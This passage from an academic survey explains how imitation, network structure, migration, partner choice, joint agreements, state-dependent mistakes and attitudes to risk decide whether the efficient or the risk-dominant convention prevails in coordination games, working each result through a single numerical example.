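When people copy the successful, whether the efficient convention, A, prevails depends on how many of them reconsider at once. Miękisz proved that if they reconsider one at a time, and mistakes are rare but stay at a fixed rate, a large enough population spends most of its time with nearly everyone playing the inefficient convention, B. A lucky period then adds only one A player, so A needs many lucky periods to spread. If everyone reconsiders together, a single lucky period can convert the whole population, and A keeps its advantage as long as mistakes are not too common. In most large populations, people reconsider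 at different times, so the argument from lucky pairings is more convincing for small groups.

### Imitators who respond gradually

Robson and Vega-Redondo also assume that everyone who reconsiders chooses the action with the higher average payoff, however small the difference. People may instead be only somewhat more likely to copy an action with a higher payoff. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) study such rules in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*. At most one person changes action at a time, and only to an action that somebody is already using. The action with the higher average payoff is more likely to gain a user than to lose one. Payoffs are again averages over all possible opponents.

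Under these rules, a single mistake can by chance spread through the whole population in either direction. Counting mistakes therefore cannot separate the two conventions, and the outcome depends on how likely each takeover is. Let r(x) be the chance that A gains a user divided by the chance that it loses one, when a share x of the population plays A. If mistakes are very rare and the population is large, the sign of

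$$\int_0^1 \log r(x)\,dx$$

determines which convention prevails. A wins if the integral is positive and B wins if it is negative.

In the simplest case, log r(x) is proportional to the difference between the two average payoffs, which is 8x − (6 − 2x) = 10x − 6 in the running game. Its average over all values of x is −1, so B prevails. By the same calculation, the safe convention prevails in any coordination game with two actions.

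The efficient convention can still win if people respond very strongly to high payoffs. Suppose the chance of copying someone depends only on that person's payoff, and the logarithm of that chance is proportional to some power of the payoff. As x goes from 0 to 1, the average payoff of A players rises from 0 to 8, while that of B players falls from 6 to 4. A has both the highest and the lowest payoffs, and a higher power gives more weight to the highest. B still wins narrowly if the power is 3, but A wins if it is 4.

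Gradual responses also remove the conflict between rare mistakes and many rounds. Ellison and colleagues prove that when imitators respond gradually, the long-run result with many rounds is close to the result without luck in the pairing, even when mistakes are vanishingly rare. Luck thus helps the efficient convention over many rounds only if people react fully to any difference in payoffs.

### What imitators have to see

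B players can learn to copy A only if they see A players who have met each other. They never do if people compare themselves only with the partner they have just met. Two partners who make the same choice earn the same as each other, so neither has a reason to switch. When an A player meets a B player, the A player earns nothing and the B player earns 4, so only the A player has a reason to switch, and A can only lose users.

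Comparing oneself with a random member of the population is not enough either. Suppose one person in an all-A population plays B by mistake and earns 4. Their partner earns nothing and, if they happen to pick the B player for comparison, switches to B. The next period then has two B players, whose partners may also switch, and by chance this can continue until everybody plays B. One mistake can therefore move the population from all-A to all-B, but moving it back takes two, so the safe convention prevails when mistakes are rare. Under Robson and Vega-Redondo's rule, by contrast, the person who earned nothing would see that A players did well on average.

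Some people copy the highest earner they can see instead of comparing averages. This may be realistic where a few successes attract attention, as when people try to become actors or professional athletes. If everyone can see everyone else, copying the highest earner makes the efficient convention, A, even more secure than comparing averages does. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) explains that a single pair of A players anywhere is then enough to keep A in use, so dislodging A once everyone plays it takes mistakes by half the population. In a group of ten, that means five people, compared with four when people compare averages.

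Most people can observe only some of the others. In *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) modelled people on a circle who play with their neighbours and copy the neighbour who earned most, unless they earned more themselves. Suppose each person plays the running game with the person on either side and earns the sum of the two payoffs. If everyone plays A and two adjacent people switch to B by mistake, each earns 6 + 4 = 10. The A players next to them earn only 8, but each has another neighbour who earns 16 by playing A, so they stay with A. The two B players see nobody who earns more than 10, so they stay with B.

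The pair of B players can therefore survive until another mistake enlarges it, and a series of single mistakes can take the population to all-B. By contrast, two adjacent A players in an otherwise all-B population earn 8 each and see B neighbours earning 10, so they switch back to B. The safe convention therefore prevails on this circle.

### Seeing beyond one's own partners

Three adjacent A players can survive on the same circle when everyone else plays B. The one in the middle earns 16, and the two at the ends see this and stay with A. But the block doesn't grow, because the nearest B players see only the A player at the end, who earns 8, and B players, who earn 10 or 12.

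If people can also see what their neighbours' neighbours earn, the nearest B player on each side sees an A player earning 16 and switches to A. The block of A players then grows until it covers the circle. B cannot spread in the same way, since a person with two B neighbours earns at most 12. Three mistakes are enough to move the population away from all-B. To move it away from all-A, mistakes must break up every block of three A players, so at least a third of the population must make one. The efficient convention therefore prevails on a circle of more than nine people.

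Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, proved a similar result for networks in general. If people see somewhat beyond their own partners, and do not interact with too much of the population, only the efficient action can spread from a small group to everybody. On Ellison's circle, by contrast, the safe action spreads when people give best replies to their neighbours. Weidenholzer shows that the efficient convention is the only long-run outcome if the network contains more separate neighbourhoods than there are people in its smallest neighbourhood. A few mistakes can then establish the efficient action in the smallest neighbourhood, while removing it requires a mistake in every separate neighbourhood.

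Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Imitation and the role of information in overcoming coordination failures*, found that observing people beyond one's own partners matters even more in minimum-effort games, where a team's output depends on whoever works least. Inefficient conventions arise on every network if workers see only those they work with, but the efficient convention prevails, under a mild condition on the network, if they also see somewhat beyond that group. Letting teams see how well other teams do may therefore help an organisation escape a habit of low effort.

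Having more partners can also help people who see only those partners. Suppose each person on the circle plays with the three nearest people on each side, and six adjacent people in an all-B population play A by mistake. The two in the middle each have five A partners and earn 40, while a person surrounded by B players earns 36. The B players next to the block see the 40 and switch, so A spreads. But larger neighbourhoods require a larger block of A players to start the spread, and fewer such blocks fit on the circle. Weidenholzer's argument guarantees the efficient convention in populations of more than 36 when each person has six partners, and in populations of more than 400 when each has 20.

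The number of partners therefore has two opposing effects. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, tested the overall effect in about 1.12 million computer simulations of circles with 20 to 60 people. After rescaling, the payoffs were the same as in the running game, except that matching on B gave 5.6 instead of 6. People copied the action with the highest payoff per meeting among those they could see, and erred between 1% and 10% of the time. The efficient convention was generally less common when people had more partners or met the same partners more often. It was more common in larger populations and when people could see more of the others' payoffs. It made little difference whether everyone reconsidered at once or some people skipped a period, but the simulations covered only small chances of skipping and did not include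 Miękisz's case, in which people reconsider one at a time.

People may also meet partners from the whole population but learn only from their acquaintances, as in Khan's (2013) *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*. The paper gives the example of punctuality. Two people who agree to meet do best if both arrive on time, but someone who is punctual when the other is late wastes time waiting. Each person copies the most successful of their acquaintances, or keeps their own behaviour if it did better.

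In this model, the efficient convention is always a long-run outcome, but the safe one may be too. Khan gives an example of ten people in a row, each of whom knows only their immediate neighbours. Suppose everyone plays A until the second and third people play B by mistake, and they happen to meet the first and fourth people respectively. The first person earns nothing and switches to B, because the only person they know, the second, earned 4. In later periods, B can spread along the row if the next A player and that player's neighbour further along both happen to meet B players. Two mistakes can therefore upset either convention, and each prevails for a positive share of the time.

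This cannot happen if everybody knows at least four others and the population has at least six members. Two people who play B by mistake can meet at most two A players, so at most four people fail to earn 8. Anyone who compares five payoffs, their own and those of four acquaintances, therefore sees at least one A player who earned 8, and will choose A. Khan shows that the efficient convention is also the only long-run outcome if everyone in a connected network knows the same number of people, even if that number is two.

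## Moving, choosing partners and switching together

In the models so far, people can change their actions but not their partners. Two A players in a population that otherwise plays B benefit from each other only if they happen to be matched. If they could arrange to meet, it would matter much less that A is a poor reply to the population as a whole.

### Moving to a better town

*Competition Among Conventions* (Oechssler, 1993) divides a population into towns whose residents deal only with one another. At the start, every action is the convention of some town. Occasionally a person reconsiders, looks at what people are doing in every town, and makes no mistake in picking the town and action that would currently give the highest payoff.

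Suppose people play the running game in two towns, one at A and one at B. A resident of B-town who reconsiders can stay and earn 6, or move, adopt A and earn 8. Everyone who reconsiders therefore moves, and B-town empties. Movers switch to A because a B player in A-town earns only 4, and they run no risk by switching because they meet no B players there. Oechssler proves that if the efficient convention is a strict equilibrium and the process settles down, every inhabited town ends up with an efficient convention. One of the paper's examples is European free trade, which spread as countries left the protectionist camp to join the European Community.

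A-town can attract people even if the towns have some contact with each other. Suppose half the population starts in each town. A share δ of each person's meetings is reserved for fellow townspeople, and the rest are with random members of the whole population. Playing A in A-town then earns 4 + 4δ on average, and playing B in B-town earns 5 + δ, so A-town is more attractive if δ is above one third. Half of the random meetings are also with fellow townspeople, so more than two thirds of all meetings must be local. Each new arrival in A-town makes A players more common in the random meetings, which increases A-town's advantage. If δ is below one third, people move to B-town instead.

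Oechssler's first model assumes that a town with the efficient convention already exists. *Decentralization and the Coordination Problem* (Oechssler, 1994) instead starts with groups that each contain a random mix of A and B players. To attract people, a group must offer A players more than 6, the most that B can earn anywhere. This requires more than 75% of the group to play A, compared with the 60% that makes A the better reply within it. Oechssler proves that everyone ends up playing A if the A players in just one group number at least 75% of its members plus one person.

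The table shows how likely this is in a population of 1,000 if each person has an even chance of starting with A.

| People in each group | A players needed in one group | Chance that at least one group has them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 66% |
| 20 | 16 | 26% |
| 50 | 39 | 0.09% |

If the same 1,000 people all met at random and replied to the whole population, they would almost certainly end at all-B, because they would start well below 60% A. Small groups help because their composition varies more, and one unusual group is enough to bring the whole population to all-A. The population may also reach all-A when no group meets the condition, so the true chances are at least as high as those in the table. If groups stay the same size, adding more of them makes the efficient convention almost certain. With 5,000 people in groups of ten, the chance calculated as in the table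 would be over 99%.

No similar condition guarantees the inefficient convention. Even if every group but one plays only B, the B players in the remaining group may happen to leave first. The A players they leave behind then form a group that everyone else wants to join.

Ely's *Local Conventions* (2002) adds mistakes to a model of this kind. People can move freely, and each location has room for everyone. Suppose 100 people all live in one town and play B, while a second town stands empty. If one person moves to the empty town by mistake and plays A, anyone who follows can expect to earn 8, so a single mistake can start a move to the efficient convention. If everyone instead plays A, a lone B player in the empty town attracts nobody unless about a quarter of the population also plays B by mistake in the original town, so that A players there earn less than 6.

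Ely finds that only efficient actions survive in the long run when people choose their action and location at the same time. If they can change location much less often than their action, the efficient action may not prevail, but the share of time people spend playing it does not shrink to zero, however rare moves become. In Ellison's model of fixed neighbourhoods, by contrast, the safe convention prevails.

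### When the better town is full

Real towns may not have room for everyone who wants to live in them, and some people will not leave home. *On the Co-existence of Conventions* (Anwar, 2002) therefore limits how many people can live on each of two islands.

Suppose 200 people play the running game, and neither island can hold more than 150. When both islands play B, people are indifferent between them, so one island may by chance have only 50 residents. A becomes the better reply there once about 30 of them play A by mistake. People from the other island then move in until the A island holds 150. It would take about 60 mistakes to return that island to B, so A is well protected.

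The 50 people left on the other island would like to move but cannot. As in an isolated population, the safe convention, B, has the advantage because switching them to A takes about 30 mistakes and switching them back takes only about 20. In the long run, one island plays A and the other plays B. The average payoff is 7.5, compared with 6 if everyone played B.

If each island can hold only 110 people, the smaller one always has at least 90. Switching the smaller island from B to A then takes about 54 mistakes, while switching a full island from A back to B takes about 44, so both islands play B in the long run. The two switches take the same number of mistakes when the limit is 120, and above that limit the two conventions coexist.

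Movement can also make the efficient convention easier to upset. If a little over a quarter of the people on the A island play B by mistake, A players there earn less than 6 and would rather live on the B island. As they leave, the people who made mistakes become a larger share of those who remain. Anwar finds that coexistence requires a higher limit, about 141 in this example, when people may keep their current action for a while before reconsidering it.

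*Social Planners and Local Conventions* (Shi, 2011) shows that departures can matter even when everyone reconsiders their action in every period, if the two conventions have nearly equal payoffs. For example, if matching on A gave 10, matching on B gave 9, and mismatches still gave 0 and 4, the limit for coexistence would be about 133 instead of the 120 that Anwar's original formula gives. In the running game, the limit remains 120 for large populations.

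If the islands have different limits, the one with the lower limit gets the efficient convention, A. Suppose 200 people live on two islands, one that can hold 130 and one that can hold 170. If the first island plays A, 70 people are left playing B on the other, and switching them to A takes about 42 mistakes. If the second island plays A, only 30 people are left playing B, and 18 mistakes are enough. The population therefore stays longer in the arrangement where the island with the lower limit plays A.

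This gives each island a reason to restrict entry. Shi considers planners who set the rules for their own location and want the highest average payoff there. In our example, no pair of limits that are both above 120 is stable, because an island without the tighter limit could gain by setting its limit below the other's. Planners who care about the total payoff of their residents, and so want more of them, forbid migration altogether, and both islands end up at B.

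V. Bhaskar and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2004 that losses from moving can keep two conventions in use even if towns have plenty of room for newcomers. Suppose people who move cannot change their action immediately. A B player who moves to an A-town then earns 4 at first, instead of the 6 from staying, so someone who looks only one period ahead will stay. The efficient convention spreads through migration only if newcomers can adopt it quickly or are patient enough to accept the initial loss.

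However, easier movement may also make people worse off. *Coordination of Mobile Labor* (Steiner, 2006) finds this possibility in a model where players face one of many coordination problems and can leave it for another. The model involves strategic choice under uncertainty rather than learning.

### Choosing partners one at a time

People can also choose partners without moving. The effect on conventions depends on who must agree to a link, who pays for it, and whether people can change their links and their action at the same time.

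In Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts's 2002 model, a link needs both people's consent and takes something from each one's payoff, and people revise their links and actions separately. Suppose a link takes 1 from each partner in the running game. An A player then refuses to link with a B player, because they would earn nothing from it and lose 1. If someone in an all-B population plays A by mistake, they may drop their links before they reconsider their action. With no partners, they then have no reason to return to B. If a second person does the same, the two can link and earn a net 7 each.

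More people can join them in this way, one mistake at a time. But the efficient convention can also break down one mistake at a time, because A players drop anyone who starts to play B, and the B players can then link with one another. The population may also divide into separate groups of A and B players. Jackson and Watts found that several patterns of play can be stochastically stable when people choose their partners. So the freedom to refuse B players removes the safe convention's advantage without giving one to the efficient convention. People linked to B players still choose their action to suit those partners, even if they could earn more by changing both their partners and their action.

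In Sanjeev Goyal and Vega-Redondo's 2005 model, people can change their partners and their actions at the same time. Whoever proposes a link pays for it, and the other person cannot refuse. In the long run, everyone adopts the safe action if links cost less than a certain amount, and the efficient action if they cost more.

The choice facing a newcomer to the running game shows why a higher cost per link favours A. The newcomer has no links and must pay for each one. If they choose A, they link only to A players. If they choose B, they link to everyone when the cost is below 4, and only to B players when it is between 4 and 6. The table shows how many A players there must be for the newcomer to choose A.

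| Cost of a link | Share of A players above which A pays more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 25% |

A link to an A player earns more than any link to a B player, so the same cost takes a smaller share of its value. When links are expensive, a few links to A players are therefore better than many links to B players. The effect is weaker for people who already have links that others pay for. If most of those links come from B players, switching to A means giving up payoffs that cost them nothing.

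Limiting the number of links can also help the efficient convention. Suppose each person in a population of 100 can propose only five links, and ten people play A. A person with no incoming links can play A, link to five of the A players and earn 8 from each, before costs. Playing B would earn at most 6 from each link, so this person does better with A even though 90% of the population plays B. Mathias Staudigl and Simon Weidenholzer showed in 2014 that the efficient convention prevails over a wider range of payoffs and costs when people can support only a limited number of links.

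Messages may serve the same purpose as links. Oechssler describes models in which people send each other a message before they play, and the message does not itself affect payoffs. In an all-B population, a few people might send a new message, play A with anyone who sends it back, and play B with everyone else. They earn 8 with one another and 6 with the rest, so they do better than the B players even though they cannot choose whom they meet. This does not work if many people already send the message and play B. As long as nobody uses the message as a signal for A, these people earn 6 like everyone else, so learning does not remove them.

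### Agreeing to switch

People who cannot choose their partners may still reach agreements with the ones they have. In *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Newton (2008) adds such agreements to Young's model of learning from past deals.

When landlords and tenants play the running game and hear about eight of the last 16 deals, leaving all-A takes four mistakes and leaving all-B takes five, so the safe convention, B, prevails. If a landlord and a tenant occasionally discuss their contract and can change it together, they may switch from B to A, since both gain, but never from A to B. Five such switches have the same effect on later landlords and tenants as five mistakes by one side.

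Such agreements change the outcome only if they are more common than mistakes. If they were equally rare, leaving all-B would still take five rare events and leaving all-A only four. Newton writes the probability of a joint switch as ε^λ, where ε is the probability of a mistake. He shows that for large samples, the running game's efficient convention prevails if λ is at most 2/3. If people make a mistake once in 1,000 deals, for example, they must agree to switch at least once in 100. If they make a mistake once in a million deals, agreeing to switch once in 10,000 is enough.

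Newton's main criterion, coalitional stochastic stability, treats mistakes as vanishingly rare compared with agreements that benefit everyone involved, and agreements in large groups as vanishingly rare compared with those in small ones. In two-player games with two actions, it selects the efficient convention if one convention is better for both players, and the risk-dominant convention if the players disagree about which is better. Newton also expects change sooner than in models with mistakes alone, because a pair that has gained from switching is likely to do it again.

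*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* treats agreements to switch together as an ordinary part of learning rather than as rare events. Two players at B switch to A as soon as they are randomly selected as a pair, and only a mistake can bring them back. Since the players leave all-B without a mistake, the efficient convention is the only one that can last. This remains true if some groups make mistakes more often than others, provided all their mistakes become rare at the same rate.

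That argument applies to players who always play with each other. In a large population that meets at random, a pair gains little from an agreement because the two partners rarely meet again. If ten people all play B, a group that switches to A gains immediately only if it has at least eight members. A group of seven would at first earn an average of 5.33 each, down from 6, although seven A players are enough to make A the best reply for everyone. In a population of 100, the group needs at least 76 members. Agreement therefore works best when people deal repeatedly with the same few partners, or when they can organise most of the population.

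When more than two people play together, agreements between some of them can harm the rest. Newton gives an example in which three players earn 4 each in one equilibrium and 3 each in another. From the better equilibrium, two players can switch together and earn 5 each, leaving the third with nothing. The third player's best reply then takes them all to the worse equilibrium. No pair can gain by leaving it, and only an agreement among all three would take them back. Because coalitional stochastic stability assumes that pairs reach agreements far more often than larger groups do, it selects the worse equilibrium. This cannot happen in the running game, because players at all-A already earn the highest possible payoff.

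## Whether the pattern of mistakes decides the outcome

In the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young, people make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) dropped that assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Their main example has the same payoffs as the running game. At all-A, everyone already earns the highest possible payoff, so people have little reason to experiment. At all-B, people might try A in the hope that others will follow.

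Suppose people err with probability ε when B is the best reply, but with the smaller probability ε^α, where α > 1, when A is the best reply. In a large population of N people, it still takes about 0.6N mistakes to leave all-B and 0.4N to leave all-A, but the probabilities of these events are now on the order of ε^(0.6N) and ε^(0.4αN). All-B is easier to leave when 0.4α > 0.6, so the efficient convention, all-A, prevails if α > 3/2.

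With ten players, leaving all-B takes seven mistakes and leaving all-A takes four, so α must exceed 7/4. If α is 2, people who err once in 100 choices at all-B err once in 10,000 at all-A. They then spend about 56 periods at all-A for each period at all-B. If they erred once in 100 choices at both conventions, they would spend nearly all their time at all-B.

### Any stable outcome can prevail

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any finite learning process. Without mistakes, the running game can end at all-A or at all-B. The theorem shows that for any division of time between the two, such as 70% at all-A and 30% at all-B, some set of arbitrarily small mistake rates produces a long-run division arbitrarily close to it.

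To see why, suppose the mistake rates at the two conventions add up to a fixed, tiny number. If the rate at all-B makes up nearly all of that sum, the population hardly ever leaves all-A and spends nearly all its time there. If the rate at all-A makes up nearly all of it, the reverse happens. As the split shifts gradually from one extreme to the other, the share of time spent at all-A passes through every value in between. Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to reach the same conclusion for more than two conventions.

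The theorem has limits. No choice of small mistake rates can keep the population at the 60–40 mixture, because learning itself leads away from it. And to change which convention prevails, the rates must shrink at different speeds. If people always make mistakes ten times as often at all-B as at all-A, all-B still prevails as both rates approach zero.

At realistic error rates, however, a constant factor can matter a lot. If ten people make mistakes 10% of the time at all-B and 1% of the time at all-A, they spend between four and five periods at all-A for each period at all-B. The limit result would apply to them only if their mistakes were much rarer.

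Bergin and Lipman give several reasons to expect unequal mistake rates. People may experiment less when they earn more or have more experience, and they may miscalculate more often in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman also cite a result of Blume's in which mistakes at a convention quickly become rarer the longer the population has spent there, so that the long-run outcome is no longer unique. They argue that a prediction based on mistakes needs an account of why people make them, but they do not argue for any one pattern.

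### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In one such account, people are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose them. Under logit choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is proportional to the difference in expected payoff, which is 10x − 6 in the running game when a share x plays A. As mistakes become rare, how hard it is to leave a convention then depends on the total payoff lost along the way rather than the number of mistakes.

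At all-B, the first person to try A loses 6. The loss shrinks as others follow and disappears at 60% A, so the 0.6N people who switch by mistake lose 3 each on average, or 1.8N in total. At all-A, the losses start at 4 and disappear after 0.4N mistakes, for a total of 0.8N. All-B is now 2.25 times as hard to leave as all-A, compared with 1.5 times when all mistakes are equally likely.

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, worked out how far this conclusion extends. He let the logarithm of the odds be proportional to g(d), where d is the payoff advantage of A and g is any function that does not decrease as d rises. The sign of

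$$\int_0^1 g(10x-6)\,dx$$

determines which convention prevails in a large population playing the running game. A wins if the integral is positive and B wins if it is negative.

Blume's condition for the safe convention is g(−d) = −g(d), which he calls skew-symmetry. It means the chance of a mistake depends on how much the mistake loses but not on which action is mistaken. Equally likely mistakes and logit choice both satisfy it. In the running game, A's advantage ranges from −6 to 4. Under skew-symmetry, the values of g for advantages between −4 and 4 cancel out, leaving only those for advantages between −6 and −4, which favour B.

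Conversely, Blume proved that for any rule of this kind that is not skew-symmetric, the safe convention loses in some coordination game. In the running game, the asymmetry has to be fairly large for this to happen. If people follow logit choice but count only a fraction of the loss from trying A, the efficient convention prevails when that fraction is less than 1/2.25, or about 44%.

*Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (Weibull and van Damme, 1999) assumes that people can reduce their mistakes by making an effort. People lose more from a slip at all-B than at all-A, so they have more reason to be careful at all-B. Weibull and van Damme describe the safe convention's basin of attraction as deeper as well as larger. Their model supports Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result and, under some further conditions, Young's.

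Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, replies that this result comes from the assumption that people consider how much they would lose from a mistake when they decide how careful to be, not from the cost of effort. If their care depended on how content they were, the result could be different. Someone at all-B has more to lose from a mistake, but someone at all-A earns 8, compared with 6 at all-B, and so has less reason to look for something better.

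### Unusual tastes

An apparent mistake may be a sensible choice by someone with unusual preferences. In *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002), newcomers replace members of the population one at a time. Newcomers' payoffs vary randomly around the average, and each newcomer plays a best reply given their own payoffs.

The model works even with two people. When one leaves, the newcomer responds to the one who stays. Matching that person's choice instead of playing the other option gains the newcomer 6 on average if the choice is B and 4 if it is A. If both gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, 0.13% of newcomers prefer A when facing a B player, while 2.3% prefer B when facing an A player. As a result, the pair spends about 17 times as long with both playing B as with both playing A.

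One unusual newcomer is enough to upset either convention here, so we cannot distinguish them by counting deviations. Myatt and Wallace conclude that the likelihood of deviations matters as much as their number. If the value of matching on B varied more between people, with a standard deviation of 4, then 6.7% of newcomers would prefer A when facing a B player. As a result, the pair would spend about three times as long at all-A as at all-B.

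According to Myatt and Wallace, Blume's symmetry condition holds when payoffs vary equally in all four outcomes of the game. The safe convention then prevails as the variation shrinks. If the variation stays large, the population spends most of its time near mixtures in which a few people follow their own taste and play the less common action.

### Learners who give up when disappointed

In Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (1994), people have a fixed aspiration, which they occasionally compare with their recent average payoff plus a random shock. If the total falls short, they abandon their action and copy a randomly chosen member of the population, occasionally making a mistake. Once a single mistake has introduced a second action, these noisy reactions can spread it to the whole population.

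In a large population, the outcome depends on an integral like the one for gradual imitators. It is the average, over all shares x, of the logarithm of the ratio of a B player's chance of giving up to an A player's. A prevails if this average is positive. Suppose the shock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If people aspire to 5, the average is about 0.4, so the efficient convention prevails. If they aspire to 2, it is about −0.7, and the safe convention prevails.

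Higher aspirations help the population leave a mediocre convention. A B player earns between 4 and 6, which nearly always satisfies someone who aspires to 2, while an A player surrounded by B players earns almost nothing and soon gives up. With an aspiration of 5, B players are often dissatisfied too, even when everyone plays B. About 16% of those earning 6 give up when they reconsider, compared with 0.13% of those earning 8.

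Binmore and Samuelson find that risk dominance still matters in their model, but it applies to the chances of giving up an action, not directly to the payoffs. An action that is safe in terms of payoffs may not be safe in terms of those chances.

### Populations that mix several rules

Real populations probably contain people who make mistakes for different reasons. Newton applies Peski's mirror-image condition to each person's rule separately. If every rule satisfies it in favour of B, so does any combination of them. All-B is then stochastically stable whether people revise together or separately, and even if they alternate between rules.

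In the running game, the condition holds in favour of B for everyone who plays best replies and whose chance of a mistake depends only on their own loss. The prediction therefore holds on any network, even if some people err at a fixed rate and others follow logit choice.

The inefficient convention may not prevail among people who care about others. Newton considers rules that weigh everyone's gains and losses. If your partner is equally likely to play A or B, they earn 6 on average when you play A and 3 when you play B, so concern for them favours A. Suppose people value each point their partner earns at w points of their own. Playing A rather than B is then worth 4 + 8w against an A player, while playing B rather than A is worth 6 + 2w against a B player. A becomes the safe action once w is greater than one third, and the efficient convention then prevails even if the probability of a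 mistake depends only on the size of the loss it causes.

For people who copy the highest earner, Newton's sufficient condition requires one action to give both the higher payoff when players match and the better outcome when they mismatch. In the running game, A is better only when players match and B only when they mismatch, so the condition does not determine the outcome. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which the outcome for imitators depended on whom they could observe.

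### Deviating on purpose

People who deviate from a convention may be protesting against it. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) studies two groups that prefer different conventions. One of its examples is racial segregation on buses in the American South, where a Black passenger who refused to give up a seat defied the convention at a personal sacrifice. Such deviations are intentional if people make them only towards the convention that would benefit their group.

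Suppose 20 landowners and 40 tenants must agree on a contract. An equal contract pays both sides 5, an unequal one pays the landowner 6 and the tenant 2, and disagreement pays nothing. The equal contract has the higher total payoff and is risk-dominant. The table gives the number of people on one side who must deviate to change the other side's best reply.

| Convention | Landowners who must deviate | Tenants who must deviate |
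|---|---|---|
| Unequal contract | 6 | 22 |
| Equal contract | 15 | 19 |

If deviations are random, the population leaves the unequal contract most easily when six landowners offer equal terms by mistake. Leaving the equal contract takes at least 15 deviations, so the equal contract prevails. Hwang and colleagues find it odd that progress depends on mistakes by the people who lose from it.

If all deviations are intentional, landowners never offer equal terms when the unequal contract is in force, so only tenants can end it. That takes 22 deviations, whereas landowners can end the equal contract with 15, so the unequal and inefficient contract now prevails. If there were only 20 tenants, 11 of them could end the unequal contract, and the equal one would prevail again.

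The larger group is at a disadvantage because more of its members have to defy the convention at the same time. Hwang and colleagues show that the inefficient convention can also persist if the poorer group deviates less often, or if its members deal mostly with local partners while the richer group has wider contacts.

In the running game, by contrast, everyone prefers all-A. If people deviated only on purpose, they would sometimes leave all-B but never all-A, so the efficient convention would prevail. Whether intentional deviations help a population escape an inefficient convention therefore depends on whether its members agree about which convention is better.

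### How people err in experiments

Laboratory experiments support the ideas that people avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot and that they deviate towards what they prefer. Hwang and colleagues report that subjects in Lim and Neary (2016) failed to give a best reply 2.25% of the time when it was the action they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it was the action they liked less. The chance of a mistake also depended on the payoff from the best reply.

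Hwang and colleagues also report that 96% of decisions in Mäs and Nax (2016) were best replies. How often subjects deviated depended on how much payoff they lost by deviating, and they deviated less when the best reply was their preferred option. Newton cites these two experiments and a third, by Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton (2018), as evidence that people mostly give best replies and that their deviations are partly intentional.

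These findings are evidence against the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely, but they do not show which convention would prevail in the running game. Suppose ten people had Lim and Neary's error rates, 20.85% at all-B (the safe convention) and 2.25% at all-A (the efficient one). They would leave all-B with a probability of 0.11% per period and all-A with a probability of 0.005%. They would therefore spend about 23 periods at all-A for each period at all-B, even though a constant ratio between the error rates would not matter in the limit.

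The calculation may exaggerate the advantage of the efficient convention. When people gain more from matching on their preferred action, they usually also lose more by abandoning it, so part of the ninefold difference in error rates may reflect the larger loss. In the running game, people's preference and their wish to avoid losses conflict, because a mistake loses them 4 at the preferred convention and 6 at the other. An experiment with such payoffs could show which motive is stronger.

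### Attitudes to risk

Mistakes are not the only assumption on which the safe convention depends. In all the best-reply models above, people compare average payoffs, but A is also the riskier action, since it pays either 8 or nothing. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* replaces the average of a random payoff R with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

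People are risk-seeking if β is positive and risk-averse if it is negative. When β approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary average. In the running game, A is the better reply when the share of A players exceeds

$$\tau(\beta)=\frac{e^{6\beta}-1}{e^{8\beta}-e^{4\beta}+e^{6\beta}-1}.$$

The threshold falls from 60% to 50% when β is about 0.14. If all mistakes are equally likely, the efficient convention prevails in large populations when β is above this value. Someone with this β values an even chance of 8 or nothing at about 5.1, compared with 4 for a risk-neutral person. Under logit choice, β must exceed about 0.21, at which the same gamble is worth about 5.5. Risk aversion raises the threshold, so when β is −0.5, A becomes the better reply only above 89%.

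In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) consider populations whose members have different attitudes to risk. Suppose half of a population of 100 has a β of 1 and the other half −0.5. The risk-seekers play A once about 12% of the population does, while the risk-averse play A only once 89% does. If the risk-seekers all play A and the risk-averse all play B, nobody wants to switch.

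This split is also the long-run outcome. It takes 13 mistakes to reach it from all-B and 11 from all-A, but 38 to return to all-B and 40 to all-A. As in any even split, the average payoff is 4.5. Everyone would earn more than that at either convention, and everyone agrees that all-A is best.

In a large population with these two attitudes, the split prevails whenever the risk-seekers make up between about 24% and 78% of the total. Every split in this range has a lower average payoff than the inefficient convention, all-B, because a split needs at least 80% playing A to match it. But Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a split can be the only long-run outcome only if the two groups' thresholds are more than 50 percentage points apart, which requires very different attitudes to risk. In the example, the risk-seekers value an even chance of 8 or nothing at 7.3, and the risk-averse value it at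 1.35.

A smaller difference can instead help everyone reach the efficient convention. If most people are risk-neutral, having just over a fifth of a large population value that gamble at more than about 5.9 is enough. Suppose 25 people out of 100 have a β of 1. After about 13 others have played A by mistake, these 25 also switch to A, and about 23 more mistakes make A the best reply for everyone. Reaching all-A therefore takes about 36 mistakes, compared with about 40 to leave it.

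Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a planner could use this effect, particularly with autonomous agents whose designers can set their attitude to risk. Changing existing members takes fewer people than adding new ones, because newcomers also enlarge the population that has to switch. In a large risk-neutral population playing the running game, the planner would have to change just over 20% of the members, or add newcomers equal to just over 25% of the original number. If the rest are more cautious, changing too few people can lower the average payoff by moving the population from all-B to a split.

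## How long a population stays in the wrong convention

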